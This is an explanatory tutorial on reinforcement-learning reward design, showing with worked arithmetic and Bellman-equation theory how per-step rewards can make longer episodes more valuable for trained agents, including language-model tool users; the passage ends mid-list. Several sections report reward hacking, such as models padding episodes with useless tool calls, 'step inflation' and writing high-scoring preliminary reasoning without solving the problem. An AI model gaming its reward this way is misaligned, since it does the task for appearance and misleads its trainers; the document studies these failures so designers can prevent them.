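# When step rewards make longer episodes more valuable: how to test and design rewards for trained agents

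## Episodes, returns and what it means for length to pay

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent acts, its environment responds, and the agent receives a number, called the reward, that scores the step. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Engineers have used this method to teach simulated robots to walk, and AI companies now use it to train language models to solve mathematics problems, write software and operate computers.

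Training increases the total reward the designer specified, which may differ from the total the designer intended. For example, if every step brings a small reward, an agent can sometimes collect more by prolonging the episode than by finishing the task. Whether it can is largely a matter of arithmetic, much of which the designer can do before training starts.

### The basic terms

A *state* is the situation the agent is in, an *action* is something it can do there, and a *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. An *episode* is one run from a start state until the agent finishes, fails or runs into a cut-off: one game of chess, say, or one trip through a maze. T stands for the number of steps in it. A *step reward* is the number the agent receives for a single step, while an *outcome reward* comes once, at the end, for the result. The *return* is the sum of an episode's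 rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(T−1)r_T

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward on the eleventh step counts for about a third as much as it would on the first. The *value* of a state is the agent's expected return from that state onwards under a given policy. The aim of training is to find a policy with the highest possible expected return.

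Small changes in the rewards can make longer episodes earn lower returns instead of higher ones. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, gives several examples. An agent that balances a pole on a moving cart might earn +1 for every step the pole stays up. Its return is then the number of steps it survives, which suits a task whose goal is to last as long as possible. A robot in a maze often gets −1 per step instead, so every extra step lowers its return. One of the chapter's exercises describes a maze robot that earns +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and shows no improvement. Its return is 1 whether it escapes after ten steps or ten thousand, so it has no incentive to escape sooner.

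In another exercise, the designer adds a constant c to every reward. In a discounted task that never ends, this raises every state's value by the same amount, c/(1 − γ), so the agent's choices don't change. In a task with episodes, the agent collects c at each step until the episode ends, so with γ = 1 the return from an episode of T steps rises by cT. This term is larger for longer episodes and causes most of the trouble with step rewards.

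Designers usually also set a *time limit*, H, the number of steps after which the software ends an episode. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the Gymnasium library of training environments, explains in *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* that without a limit, an agent might wander in circles forever. Its documentation distinguishes two ways for an episode to stop. *Termination* means that the agent has reached an end defined by the task, such as success, failure or a fall. *Truncation* means that something outside the task stopped the episode, usually the time limit.

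The distinction between a real ending and a cut-off matters because many algorithms calculate the value of a step as its reward plus the estimated value of the next state. After a real ending there is no next state, so that value is zero. After a cut-off, more reward would have come, and the estimate should include it. Many implementations get this wrong. In July 2022, the Farama Foundation checked the top four search results for tutorials on the DQN algorithm and found that only one handled the difference correctly.

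A time limit can also be part of the task, as in a timed exam. Reaching it then counts as a termination, and the agent needs to observe how much time is left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows why with a small example. The agent can stay put for no reward, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a reward of -1 on every later step. The best policy is to jump on the last step, but an agent that can't observe the remaining time cannot learn it.

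### Where language models fit

A language model's text can be divided into steps in several ways. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, and the action as the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) treats a whole step of reasoning as the action. Older training methods treat the complete response as one action, as *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) explains, so every episode has T = 1 and length does not vary. The same solution might therefore count as one step, a dozen or several thousand, and the effect of a reward of 0.1 per step depends on which definition is used.

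For a model that calls tools, the natural unit is the turn, which is one message or tool call plus whatever comes back. For example, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) train a customer-service agent in *SpeechGym*. The state is a database of reservations and accounts, which the agent can inspect only through its tools. At each step, the agent either calls a tool or speaks to a simulated customer. The episode ends when the customer signals that the matter is settled, or after 50 steps. An automatic check of the result then gives a reward of 1 or 0, and an agent that runs out of steps gets 0.

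That outcome reward is *sparse*, since the agent gets only one number after dozens of decisions. Fan and colleagues train with GRPO, a method that samples several attempts at the same task (four, in their case) and compares each attempt's return with the group's average. If all four fail, every return is zero, so the group gives no training signal and the computing time is wasted. With the outcome reward alone, only 16% of groups gave a signal. So they added *dense* rewards of +0.1 for each successful tool call and −0.1 for each failed one, and kept the outcome reward at the end. Four failed attempts might now have returns of 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10, so the group still gives a signal. The share of groups that did so rose to 99.6%.

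Dense rewards also help identify which decision deserved the credit. Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment*, trained a question-answering agent that could search Wikipedia once before answering. It earned 0.2 for a search call that worked, 0.5 if the results contained the answer, up to 1.5 for the answer itself, and a little for correct formatting. When they credited the search turn separately, the agent gave exactly matching answers 50% of the time, compared with 20–30% for baselines that spread the credit over the whole episode. With only two turns, the agent couldn't earn more by prolonging the episode, but it might if the same rewards were available over thirty turns.

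A tool call either works or returns an error, but a line of mathematical reasoning has no such built-in check. Trainers therefore use a *process reward model*, a model trained to score the intermediate steps of a solution. It takes the problem, the steps so far and the newest step, and outputs a number. (An *outcome reward model* scores only the complete response.) Some developers train process reward models on human judgements of whether each step is correct. Others have a language model complete the solution many times from a given step and count how often the final answer is right. Liu and colleagues point out that the human judgements measure whether a step is sound, while the completions measure how much it contributes to the final answer.

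They also find that process reward models are often better than outcome models at picking the best of several finished solutions. The advantage is less clear in training, where process reward models are prone to *reward hacking*, in which the trained model gets high scores without doing the work the scores were supposed to measure. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, an older text, warns against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, because it might find a way to capture pieces and lose the game.

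*Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) notes that language-model training commonly uses a discount factor of γ = 1. The return is still finite because the only reward is a finite one at the end of the episode. But without discounting or a time limit, positive step rewards can add up forever unless the policy is *proper*, meaning certain to reach an end. Practice varies, and Fan and colleagues use γ = 0.99.

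### Three claims about length

The claim that longer episodes are more valuable can mean three things, only one of which describes a fault in the reward.

They may mean that a higher step limit is worth having. This is true and harmless if the agent can still stop at any point for the same return as before. Any policy that fits into H steps also fits into H + 1, since the agent can follow it and stop at the same moment. The best achievable return therefore cannot fall when the limit rises. In *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of tasks perfectly with 100 steps and 76.5% with 200. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) reports that a higher limit helped a search agent on hard cases, while the median length of its successful runs did not noticeably grow.

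The guarantee applies to the best possible policy, and a given model may perform much worse. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) raised the limit from 15 steps to 100 for models operating a computer, and most improved little or not at all. They ran out of steps less often but wrongly declared success more often.

Or they may mean that longer episodes in the data have higher returns. This can happen just because hard tasks need more steps. Suppose one customer wants six changes to a booking and another wants one. With a reward of 0.1 per successful call, the longer conversation has the higher return, even though the agent wasted no turns.

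Correlations of this kind can mislead, and they can easily run the other way. In *Fara-1.5* (2026), a study of agents that use a computer, harder examples consistently took more steps, yet successful runs were shorter than failed ones, which often continued to the 100-step cap. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) studied 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. Failures were longer when they compared the same agent's runs across tasks, but the direction reversed when they compared different agents on the same task. That second comparison has its own problem, because the agents differ in ability. A plot of return against length that pools all the tasks therefore gives very little evidence about whether the reward is at fault.

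A reward *pays for length* when, on the same task and under the same step limit, any policy that leaves steps unused has a longer alternative with a higher return, regardless of whether the task succeeds. Steps that increase the return but not the chance of success are *padding*. Paying for length is intended in pole-balancing, where the task is to keep the pole up, but it is a problem for an agent that should be answering a question.

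There is some evidence that trained agents respond to these incentives. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes "step inflation", in which the training reward and the number of steps rose together, under a reward that gave 40% of the weight to the average step score and 60% to the final verdict. This alone is weak evidence, since a model might write more steps because it is getting better. But another way of using step scores, with no penalty on steps, led the model to write single-step solutions. Both results seem hard to explain unless the reward caused them.

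Cheng and colleagues ran into a related problem when they summed the scores of a process reward model. The range of possible values then grows with the number of steps, and their model learned to write high-scoring preliminary thinking without solving the problem. In simulated control tasks, Pardo and colleagues found that an agent trained with γ = 1 that couldn't observe the time learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for staying alive. The agent seems to have failed to find a better policy, so this result doesn't prove that staying in place gave the highest return.

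Dense rewards do not always lengthen episodes. The agent that Fan and colleagues trained received 0.1 for every successful call, yet it used fewer turns after training than before. This may be partly because the untrained agent kept repeating calls that failed, and training deducted 0.1 for each of those. Some step rewards avoid the problem by design. A *telescoping* reward, for example, equals the change in a measure of progress, so without discounting the total depends only on where the episode starts and ends.

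### A running example

For example, an agent might have a question to answer and tools for looking things up. On each turn, it either calls a tool or submits an answer.

- Every turn before the last earns c = 0.1, whether or not it turned up anything useful.
- Submitting a correct answer ends the episode and earns B = 1. A wrong answer also ends it, and earns nothing.
- The time limit is H = 30 turns. An agent that has not submitted a correct answer by then does not get B.
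- There is no discounting to begin with, so γ = 1.

None of these numbers looks extreme. The reward for a correct answer is ten times the reward for a turn. Fan and colleagues also give 0.1 for a successful call, although they penalize failed calls and this reward has no such penalty. Suppose the agent has found the right answer by the end of turn 5. It can submit on turn 6, or it can keep calling tools and submit the same answer on turn 30.

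## Calculate what one more step is worth

Without discounting, a policy's return depends only on how many times the agent takes each kind of step and the reward for each. A designer can estimate both before training, then check whether a longer route to the same result earns more reward.

### Count the visits

The expected return of a policy is the expected number of visits to each state, multiplied by the reward there and added up over all the states:

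E[G] = Σ n(s) r(s)

Here n(s) is the expected number of visits to state s in one episode, and r(s) is the average reward for a step taken from s. If the reward also depends on the action, the same sum works with a count for each state-action pair. *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems* (Kallenberg, 1983) defines these counts as the expected number of times the agent is in a given state and chooses a given action.

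In the running example, suppose each tool call has a one-in-four chance of finding the answer, and the agent submits as soon as it finds it. Ignoring the time limit, it makes four calls on average and submits once, so its expected return is 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 1 = 1.4. Now suppose that once the agent has the answer, it submits with probability 0.1 on each turn and otherwise makes another call. That adds nine calls on average and raises the expected return to 2.3. Both agents always submit the right answer, so the extra 0.9 comes entirely from unnecessary calls.

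With more states, the counts come from a matrix. Let P hold the probabilities of moving from each unfinished state to each other one under the policy, and let I be the identity matrix. The sum I + P + P² + … equals (I − P)⁻¹, and its entries are the expected numbers of visits. Multiplying by the list of rewards r gives the value of every state at once:

V = (I − P)⁻¹ r

Kallenberg uses this formula for policies that visit every unfinished state a finite number of times on average. Lee and Ryu extend it to policies that may keep returning to some states forever, by counting only the visits to the other states. The uncounted visits don't change the total reward, because Lee and Ryu assume that the positive and negative rewards each have a finite total, so any state the agent returns to forever must have an average reward of zero.

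Nobody can write out P for a language model that operates a computer. But the designer can run the model a few hundred times, count the successful calls, failed calls and correct submissions per episode, and multiply each count by its reward. These products show how much of the average return comes from finishing the task and how much comes from the steps along the way.

### See what an offset does to the ranking

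An offset is a constant c added to every step reward. It raises a policy's expected return by c times the policy's average episode length, so it can't change the order of two policies with the same average episode length.

Suppose policy A succeeds 90% of the time and takes 5 steps, while policy B succeeds 60% of the time and takes 12. With a reward of 1 for success and nothing else, A earns 0.90 and B earns 0.60. Now add 0.05 to every step, including the last. A earns 0.90 + 5 × 0.05 = 1.15, and B earns 0.60 + 12 × 0.05 = 1.20. The worse policy now has the higher return. The order flips where the offset equals the difference in return divided by the difference in length:

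(0.90 − 0.60) / (12 − 5) ≈ 0.043

An offset of 0.04 would have been safe for this pair, but it might not be for another. If B were A with seven useless steps added, the two would succeed equally often, the top of the fraction would be zero, and any positive offset would put B ahead. So no positive offset is safe wherever the agent can add useless steps freely.

Negative offsets cause the opposite problem. Policy C guesses immediately, taking one step and succeeding 10% of the time. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, A still earns more than C (0.40 versus 0.00). With a penalty of 0.25, A earns −0.35 and C earns −0.15. C earns more whenever the penalty exceeds 0.2.

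Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the best policies if all routes from any given state have the same length, as in a task with a fixed number of steps, but it may change them if the lengths can differ (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*). In their example, an agent in a grid gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal. If the reward is +1 per step instead, every optimal policy avoids the goal.

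The sign of the step reward matters because ending an episode is equivalent to earning zero on every later step. Continuing is better than ending if the step reward is positive and worse if it is negative. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests making this comparison explicit when a reward is learned from human preferences, by treating a finished episode as one that continues forever with zero reward.

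*Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) chooses the sign of its rewards to suit how each task ends. In its aircraft-style landing task, Land, an episode ending generally means success, so all the rewards are negative. Its two other tasks have a fixed length, so the choice of positive rewards is arbitrary.

Experimental results match the arithmetic. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested a method called GAIL, in which an agent learns to copy an expert and a second network scores each step by how expert-like it looks. Depending on the formula, these scores are always positive or always negative. With positive scores, the agent failed to learn the task in any environment, and its episodes always ran to the time limit. Negative scores worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. Where episodes could end in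 other ways, as in an environment called GoToDoor, negative scores led to shorter episodes but fewer successes. I think this is fairly good evidence that the sign of the scores caused the failures, since episode length changed in the direction the arithmetic predicts in both cases.

An offset can also help. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained a simulated walker with a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 for each step it stayed upright, then tested it without the bonus. A bonus of 1 clearly worked best. With no bonus, the agent struggled to discover even a basic gait, and with too large a bonus, it collected the bonus and neglected the rest of the reward. Some reward for longer episodes suits this task because staying upright is part of walking, as it is of pole-balancing.

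### Add up the rewards around each loop

An agent can add useless steps most easily when it can return to an earlier state. The loop gain is the total reward it collects between leaving a state and coming back. Suppose a coding agent earns 0.3 for opening a relevant file and loses 0.2 for closing it. The loop gain is 0.1, so the agent can raise its return by opening and closing the file repeatedly. If the penalty for closing is 0.3, the gain is zero and repetition makes no difference, and if it is 0.4, each round loses 0.1.

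When actions have predictable results, this is enough to settle the question. If the agent can reach a loop with positive gain, its return is unbounded without a time limit. With a time limit, the extra return grows with the number of rounds that fit. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, state the equivalent result for costs: repeating a loop forever has infinite cost exactly when each round has positive cost. In this predictable case, their main theorem assumes that every loop has positive cost.

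*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for learning algorithms, includes a very simple example. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. In one version every reward is +1, so a round trip gains 2 and the agent should keep alternating. In the other every reward is −1, so it should end the episode as soon as it can.

A repeatable reward doesn't always create a loop with a positive total. In a delivery game that Knox and colleagues built, an ordinary road square gives a reward of −1 and a coin on it adds 1. The coins never disappear, but at best they offset the road penalty, so the agent gains nothing by driving back and forth over them. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that telescoping rewards also rule out loops with a net gain.

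The test depends on what counts as the same state. If a language model's state is its prompt plus all the text so far, the model never returns to an earlier state, even if it runs the same search twenty times, because the text keeps growing. The designer should therefore treat two situations as the same state if the same actions are available and lead to the same results and future rewards. Collecting a one-time reward does change the state, because that reward is no longer available.

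Checking that the agent eventually leaves also isn't enough. Kallenberg gives an example in which the agent leaves a rewarding loop with probability 1/n on each step. For any n, the agent is certain to leave eventually and its expected return is finite. But a larger n keeps the agent in the loop longer on average and always gives a higher expected return, so there is no best policy.

### Use the average when results are uncertain

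Often the agent can't be sure what a round will earn because, for example, a search may succeed or fail. The designer then needs to find sets of states where the agent can choose to stay forever, whatever happens by chance, and calculate the highest average reward per step it can get in them.

The average reward per step determines whether a longer episode is worth more, because it dominates the total over a long episode. Chatterjee and Doyen (2021) show in *Stochastic Processes with Expected Stopping Time* that, under standard conditions, the expected total after t steps approaches gt plus a constant, where g is the average reward per step. The constant depends on where the agent started and matters less as t grows.

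Suppose a useful search earns 0.1 and a useless one loses 0.02. If 30% of searches are useful, the average reward per search is 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.016, so an agent can keep increasing its expected total by searching forever, even though most searches lose reward. The average falls to zero when one search in six is useful. Fan and colleagues used +0.1 for a successful call and −0.1 for a failed one, which makes the average positive whenever more than half the calls succeed. An agent can easily exceed that rate by repeating a call it knows will work, although their agent didn't learn to do this.

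Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Weight-Bounded Properties in Markov Decision Processes*, work out all the cases for sets in which the agent can also get from any state to any other:

- If the highest average is positive, the agent can make its total grow without limit.
- If it is negative, the total eventually falls without limit however the agent behaves.
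- If it is zero, there may be only loops with zero gain, and staying makes no lasting difference. But the total may also swing up and down without limit, a case that Baier and colleagues call "gambling".

A fair coin toss for +1 or −1 is a gamble of this kind. Its average reward is zero, but an agent with unlimited time can keep playing until it is 10 ahead, which happens with probability 1, and then leave. A time limit removes this advantage because the runs that end with the agent behind cancel out the runs that end with it ahead.

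Baier and colleagues show that a computer can check all this efficiently for a model with finitely many states and known probabilities. The best expected return among policies certain to finish is finite exactly when no set has a positive average or allows gambling. If no reward is negative, the check only has to look for a positive reward inside any set where the agent can stay, as *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (2017) does.

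An agent can gain by delaying even when its expected return is finite. *A Unified Algorithm for Stochastic Path Problems* (Dann, Wei and Zimmert, 2022) describes an app that earns money while a visitor stays, where every visitor eventually leaves. If every policy is certain to reach an end, the expected length and return are both bounded. But suppose an agent already has the right answer, and each needless step earns 0.1 but carries a 5% chance that the customer hangs up. Submitting now earns 1, while taking one more step first earns an average of 0.1 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.05, so waiting is better.

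### Work through the running example

An agent that submits a correct answer on turn T first makes T − 1 tool calls, so its return is 0.1(T − 1) + 1.

| What the agent does | Return |
|---|---|
| Submits the right answer on turn 5 | 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 |
| Submits the right answer on turn 6 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |
| Submits a wrong answer on turn 30 | 2.9 |
| Makes 30 calls and never submits | 3.0 |
| Submits the right answer on turn 30 | 2.9 + 1 = 3.9 |

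The best plan is to find the answer, make useless calls until turn 29, and submit on turn 30. Never answering earns more than twice as much as answering correctly on turn 5. Any policy that stops early could earn another 0.1 by making one more call first, whether or not its answer is right, so this reward favors longer episodes.

Raising B fixes only part of the problem. Once B is above 2.6, a correct answer on turn 5 earns more than never answering. But waiting until turn 30 to submit still earns 2.5 more than submitting on turn 5, whatever B is, because the agent collects B either way. Even a large B may not outweigh this difference in training. If all the attempts in a GRPO group succeed, B cancels out, and their rewards differ only because of their length.

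The agent also needs to know when turn 30 is coming. Suppose it has the answer after turn 5 but can't tell how many turns remain, so it submits with the same probability on every turn. Its return is 1.5 if that probability is 1, about 2.3 if it is 0.1, and 3.0 if it is zero. The best such policy never submits. A reward that only delays the answer of an agent that can count turns can therefore stop one that can't from answering at all.

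The break-even step reward here is zero without discounting and higher with it. A small penalty makes it best to answer early. At −0.01 per call, the right answer earns 0.96 on turn 5 and 0.71 on turn 30. A larger penalty can discourage the agent from trying. At −0.1 per call, a question that needs more than ten calls has a negative return even when the agent gets it right, so the agent does better by submitting a wrong answer immediately.

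### Classify the reward

Most step rewards fit one of a few patterns. The table assumes no discounting and an agent that can see the time limit.

| Reward structure | Effect of one more step before finishing | What earns the most |
|---|---|---|
| Constant positive | Adds the same amount every time | Using all the steps, and finishing on the last one if that earns more than another step |
| Constant negative | Subtracts the same amount every time | Finishing quickly, or failing quickly if success takes too long |
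| Mixed sign | Depends on the step | Repeating a loop if its average reward is positive |
| Outcome only | Nothing, unless it changes the chance of success | Succeeding, however long it takes |
| Payment once per milestone | Adds something only if the agent reaches a new milestone | Collecting the milestones, including any the task doesn't need |
| Payment for each turn a milestone is held | Adds the payment again | Reaching the milestone early and staying there |

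Rewards that mix positive and negative values need the most care, because a penalty somewhere in a loop is little evidence of whether repeating the loop increases total reward. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) describes the simpler failures that occur when rewards are all positive or all negative. Positive rewards encourage an agent to go in circles or make tiny movements near the states an expert visited, while negative rewards encourage it to end the episode without completing the task.

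The last two rows can look almost identical in code. The question-answering agent that Zeng and colleagues trained could search only once, so leaving aside formatting, it could earn at most 2.2: 0.2 for a working call, 0.5 for useful results and 1.5 for a correct answer. If the same agent had 30 turns, it could repeat the successful search 29 times and then answer, for a return of 21.8. Giving the 0.5 only once would cut this to 7.8, but each repeated search would still add 0.2. The return would stay at 2.2 however many times the agent searched only if both rewards were available just once.

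## Check that every policy worth learning comes to an end

Comparing policies by their returns only makes sense if those returns are finite. If an agent never finishes an episode, its total reward may be infinite or may never converge. Researchers have studied this problem since the 1960s, usually in terms of minimizing costs, and their conditions for avoiding it are easy to restate for rewards. A small positive reward on every step is often enough to violate those conditions.

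### Proper and improper policies

A policy is *proper* if it reaches the end of the episode with probability 1 from every state, and *improper* otherwise. Both terms describe *stationary* policies, which choose actions with the same probabilities each time they are in a given state.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.231 Dynamic Programming Lecture 17* gives a simple test for tasks with finitely many states. A policy is proper if it has some chance of reaching the end from every state. Suppose that, from any state, the agent has at least a 1% chance of finishing within the next 10 steps. The chance that it is still going is at most 0.99 after 10 steps, at most 0.99² after 20, and so on towards zero. So the agent is certain to finish, and takes at most 10/0.01 = 1,000 steps on average.

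An improper policy has a set of states that the agent never leaves once inside. A coding agent that opens a file whenever it is closed and closes it whenever it is open has an improper policy. An agent that has a one-in-a-million chance of submitting its answer on each turn has a proper policy, although it takes a million turns on average to finish.

The test needs a finite number of states, but an agent that can see its whole history may have infinitely many. Suppose it submits on turn 1 with probability 1/2 and, if it is still going, on turn 2 with probability 1/3, on turn 3 with probability 1/4, and so on. The chance that it is still going after t turns is 1/(t + 1), which falls to zero, so it is certain to finish. But its average length is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite, and so is its expected return if every turn earns 0.1. For tasks with infinitely many states, *Proper Policies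 in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas, 2017) counts a policy as proper only if its expected number of steps is finite, which rules this policy out.

### When the standard methods work

Many methods for finding the best policy rely on *Bellman's equation*, which sets the value of a state equal to the best available sum of the next reward and the value of whatever state follows:

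V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and a finished episode has value 0. *Value iteration* starts with a guess for V, puts it into the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats. With a discount factor below 1 and bounded rewards, it converges to the right answer from any first guess, but without discounting it may not.

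Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis give conditions under which it does, even if some rewards are positive and others negative. Put in terms of rewards, they are:

- A finished episode stays finished and earns nothing more.
- At least one policy is proper.
- Every improper policy has a return of minus infinity from at least one starting state.
- Each state offers a finite number of actions. (An infinite range of actions is also allowed if it includes its own endpoints and small changes in the action don't cause jumps in the results.)

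Bellman's equation then has exactly one solution, the best achievable return from each state, and at least one optimal policy is proper. Value iteration converges to that solution from any first guess. *Policy iteration* calculates the value of the current policy, switches to any actions that look better, and repeats. It also works if it starts from a proper policy.

The proof relies on every improper policy having a total reward of minus infinity from some start. Suppose a finite V solves the equation, and the agent always takes the maximizing actions. Applying the equation t times shows that V equals the expected reward over the next t steps plus the expected V of the state the agent has reached. If this policy were improper, the reward would fall to minus infinity from some start as t grows, but both V terms stay finite, so the policy must be proper. Its episodes therefore end, the final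 V term goes to zero, and V equals the policy's return. If there were two solutions, each would be the return of a proper policy that does at least as well as the other, so the solutions must be equal.

These conditions make it infinitely bad never to finish, so the best policy finishes. They don't require every policy to be proper (certain to finish), which is useful because most agents are able to go on forever without finishing.

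### How a positive step reward breaks the conditions

Take the running example without its time limit, at the point where the agent has found the right answer. It can submit for a reward of 1, or make another call for a reward of c and be in the same position as before. Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, analyze a task of exactly this form. Bellman's equation is

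V = max(c + V, 1)

A proper policy exists, since the agent can submit immediately. The improper policy is to make calls forever. With c = 0.1, its return is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + …, which is plus infinity, so the reward breaks the condition that improper policies have a return of minus infinity. The equation now has no finite solution, because 0.1 + V is larger than V for every finite V.

Both standard methods fail because making another call before submitting always raises the return. Value iteration from a first guess of 0 gives 1, then 1.1, then 1.2. Each number is the best return with that many turns left, so the thirtieth is 3.9, matching the earlier table's return for submitting on turn 30, and the numbers keep rising. Policy iteration starts with "submit now", which is worth 1. Making one more call first would be worth 1.1, so policy iteration switches to making calls forever. Under Bertsekas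 and Tsitsiklis's conditions, it can't switch to a policy that never ends, because any improvement on a proper policy is also proper.

| Reward per call | Return from never submitting | Solutions for V | Value iteration from a first guess of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | Minus infinity | 1 | Falls by 0.1 a round and reaches 1 after 40 rounds |
| 0 | 0 | Every number from 1 upwards | Stays at 5 |
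| 0.1 | Plus infinity | None | Rises by 0.1 a round forever |

Bertsekas and Yu prove that whenever a proper policy exists but the best return is infinite, Bellman's equation has no finite solution.

Some positive rewards are harmless. For example, the agent might earn a one-time bonus of 0.5 for its first useful search and lose 0.01 on every other step before it submits. If it never submits, its total reward still falls to minus infinity, so the conditions hold. The loop test therefore checks whether the positive rewards can offset the negative ones forever.

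### Loops with zero gain

The middle row of the table describes a reward for the outcome only, a very common design for language models. It doesn't meet the conditions either, because an agent that never submits earns 0, not minus infinity.

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis give a small example of what can go wrong. In state X, the agent can finish with a reward of 1 or move to state Y with no reward. From Y it can only go back to X, again with no reward. The best return is 1, but Bellman's equation requires only that V(X) is the larger of 1 and V(Y), and that V(Y) = V(X), so any V(X) of 1 or more satisfies it.

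Suppose the agent first estimates that X and Y are each worth 5. The estimate for X stays at 5 because X leads to Y, and the estimate for Y stays at 5 because Y leads back to X, so the mistake is never corrected. An agent that acts on these estimates will go round the loop forever and earn 0, though it expects 5.

Learning the correct values helps, but the agent may still never finish. If it knows that both states are worth 1, finishing and moving to Y look equally good, and it will never finish if it breaks the tie the wrong way. Lee and Ryu use a similar example to point out that methods such as Q-learning, which learn the value of each action and pick the best, can produce a bad policy from good values. The maze robot that earned +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise has the same problem.

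One remedy is to start with low estimates. Bertsekas and Yu show that if the best return is finite, and proper policies can achieve a return of at least zero from every state, value iteration converges from any initial guess no higher than the true values. For a task that gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, value iteration therefore converges when it starts from zero.

You can also subtract a small amount δ from every step reward. If the best return was finite before, every improper policy now has a return of minus infinity from some state, while a proper policy loses only δ times its expected episode length. With δ = 0.01, finishing immediately from X earns 0.99, going round the loop once first earns 0.97, and going round forever earns minus infinity. As δ shrinks, the best return approaches the best that any proper policy could earn under the original rewards. Subtracting δ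 can break ties, but it doesn't cancel a bonus larger than δ. If each call earns 0.1, subtracting 0.01 leaves 0.09, so never submitting still has an infinite return.

The best proper policy may also be worse than never finishing. Suppose a wrong answer earns −1, everything else earns 0, and the agent has no way of finding the right answer. Never submitting then earns 0, while every proper policy earns −1. Value iteration gives 0 if it starts from 0 and −1 if it starts from −5, so the result depends on the initial value estimate. A designer can fix this by adding a small penalty per step and letting the agent end the episode with "I don't know" for a reward of 0, which makes saying so immediately the best policy.

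With mixed rewards, even the true values can fail to satisfy Bellman's equation. In an example from Bertsekas and Yu, a coin toss sends the agent into one of two endless loops. Its running total alternates −1, 1, −1, 1 in one loop and 1, −1, 1, −1 in the other. Neither total settles, so Bertsekas and Yu's definition, put in terms of rewards, uses the lowest level the total keeps returning to, which makes each loop worth −1. Before the toss, however, the two possible totals average 0 at every step, so the starting state is worth 0, whereas Bellman's equation would give it −1, the average of the two loops' values.

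### Policies that end as slowly as they like

The other counterexample in Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis contains no improper policy. On each step, the agent chooses a number u above 0 and at most 1. It earns u, and the episode ends with probability u. The episode lasts 1/u steps on average, so the average return is u × 1/u = 1 whatever the agent chooses. The episode lasts a single step with u = 1 and an average of 1,000 steps with u = 0.001.

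Again, every V from 1 upwards solves Bellman's equation. If the agent estimates the state's value at 5, choosing u appears to earn u + (1 − u) × 5 = 5 − 4u. A tiny u brings this arbitrarily close to 5, so the estimate never comes down. The example breaks the condition on the range of actions, because u can approach 0 without reaching it. If the designer required u to be at least 0.01, the error would shrink by 1% a round and the estimate would fall towards 1.

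In some problems, the average return can grow without limit as episodes get longer. In the *blackmailer's dilemma*, which MIT OpenCourseWare uses as a warning, a blackmailer demands u on each step, and the victim stops paying for good with probability u². The episode lasts 1/u² steps on average, so the average return is 1/u. Demands of 0.1 bring in 10 on average, and demands of 0.01 bring in 100. Under every stationary policy, the episode is certain to end and the average return is finite, but a smaller demand always brings in more, so no stationary policy is best.

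The blackmailer can do even better by lowering the demand over time. Demands of 0.4, 0.4/2, 0.4/3 and so on add up to infinity, and the chance that the victim ever refuses is only about one in four, so the expected return is infinite.

In each case, the return is the reward per step divided by the probability of ending at each step. If slowing down reduces both by the same proportion, as in the example with a return of 1, the return stays the same. If the reward falls by a smaller proportion than the probability, or doesn't fall at all, the agent gains by making the episode longer.

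### When no policy can go on forever

Most of these difficulties disappear in a *transient* decision process, in which every stationary policy is proper and the expected length of an episode therefore has an upper limit. (With infinitely many states or actions, the limit is an extra assumption.)

According to Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, Eaton and Zadeh introduced proper policies in 1962 while working out how to catch a randomly moving target in the shortest expected time. Eaton and Zadeh called this a problem of pursuit. Derman later called it the first passage problem, and Whittle called it "transient programming". Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis added a fourth name, the stochastic shortest path problem.

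In 1969, Veinott published a proof, which he credited to Hoffman, that value iteration is a *contraction* in a transient process. This means that each round shrinks the error by at least a fixed fraction, as it does with discounting, provided the error is measured on the right scale. The lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare has a short version of the argument:

1. For each state s, let L(s) be the longest expected time to the end under any policy.
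2. Taking a step uses up one unit of time, so the expected value of L after the step is at most L(s) − 1.
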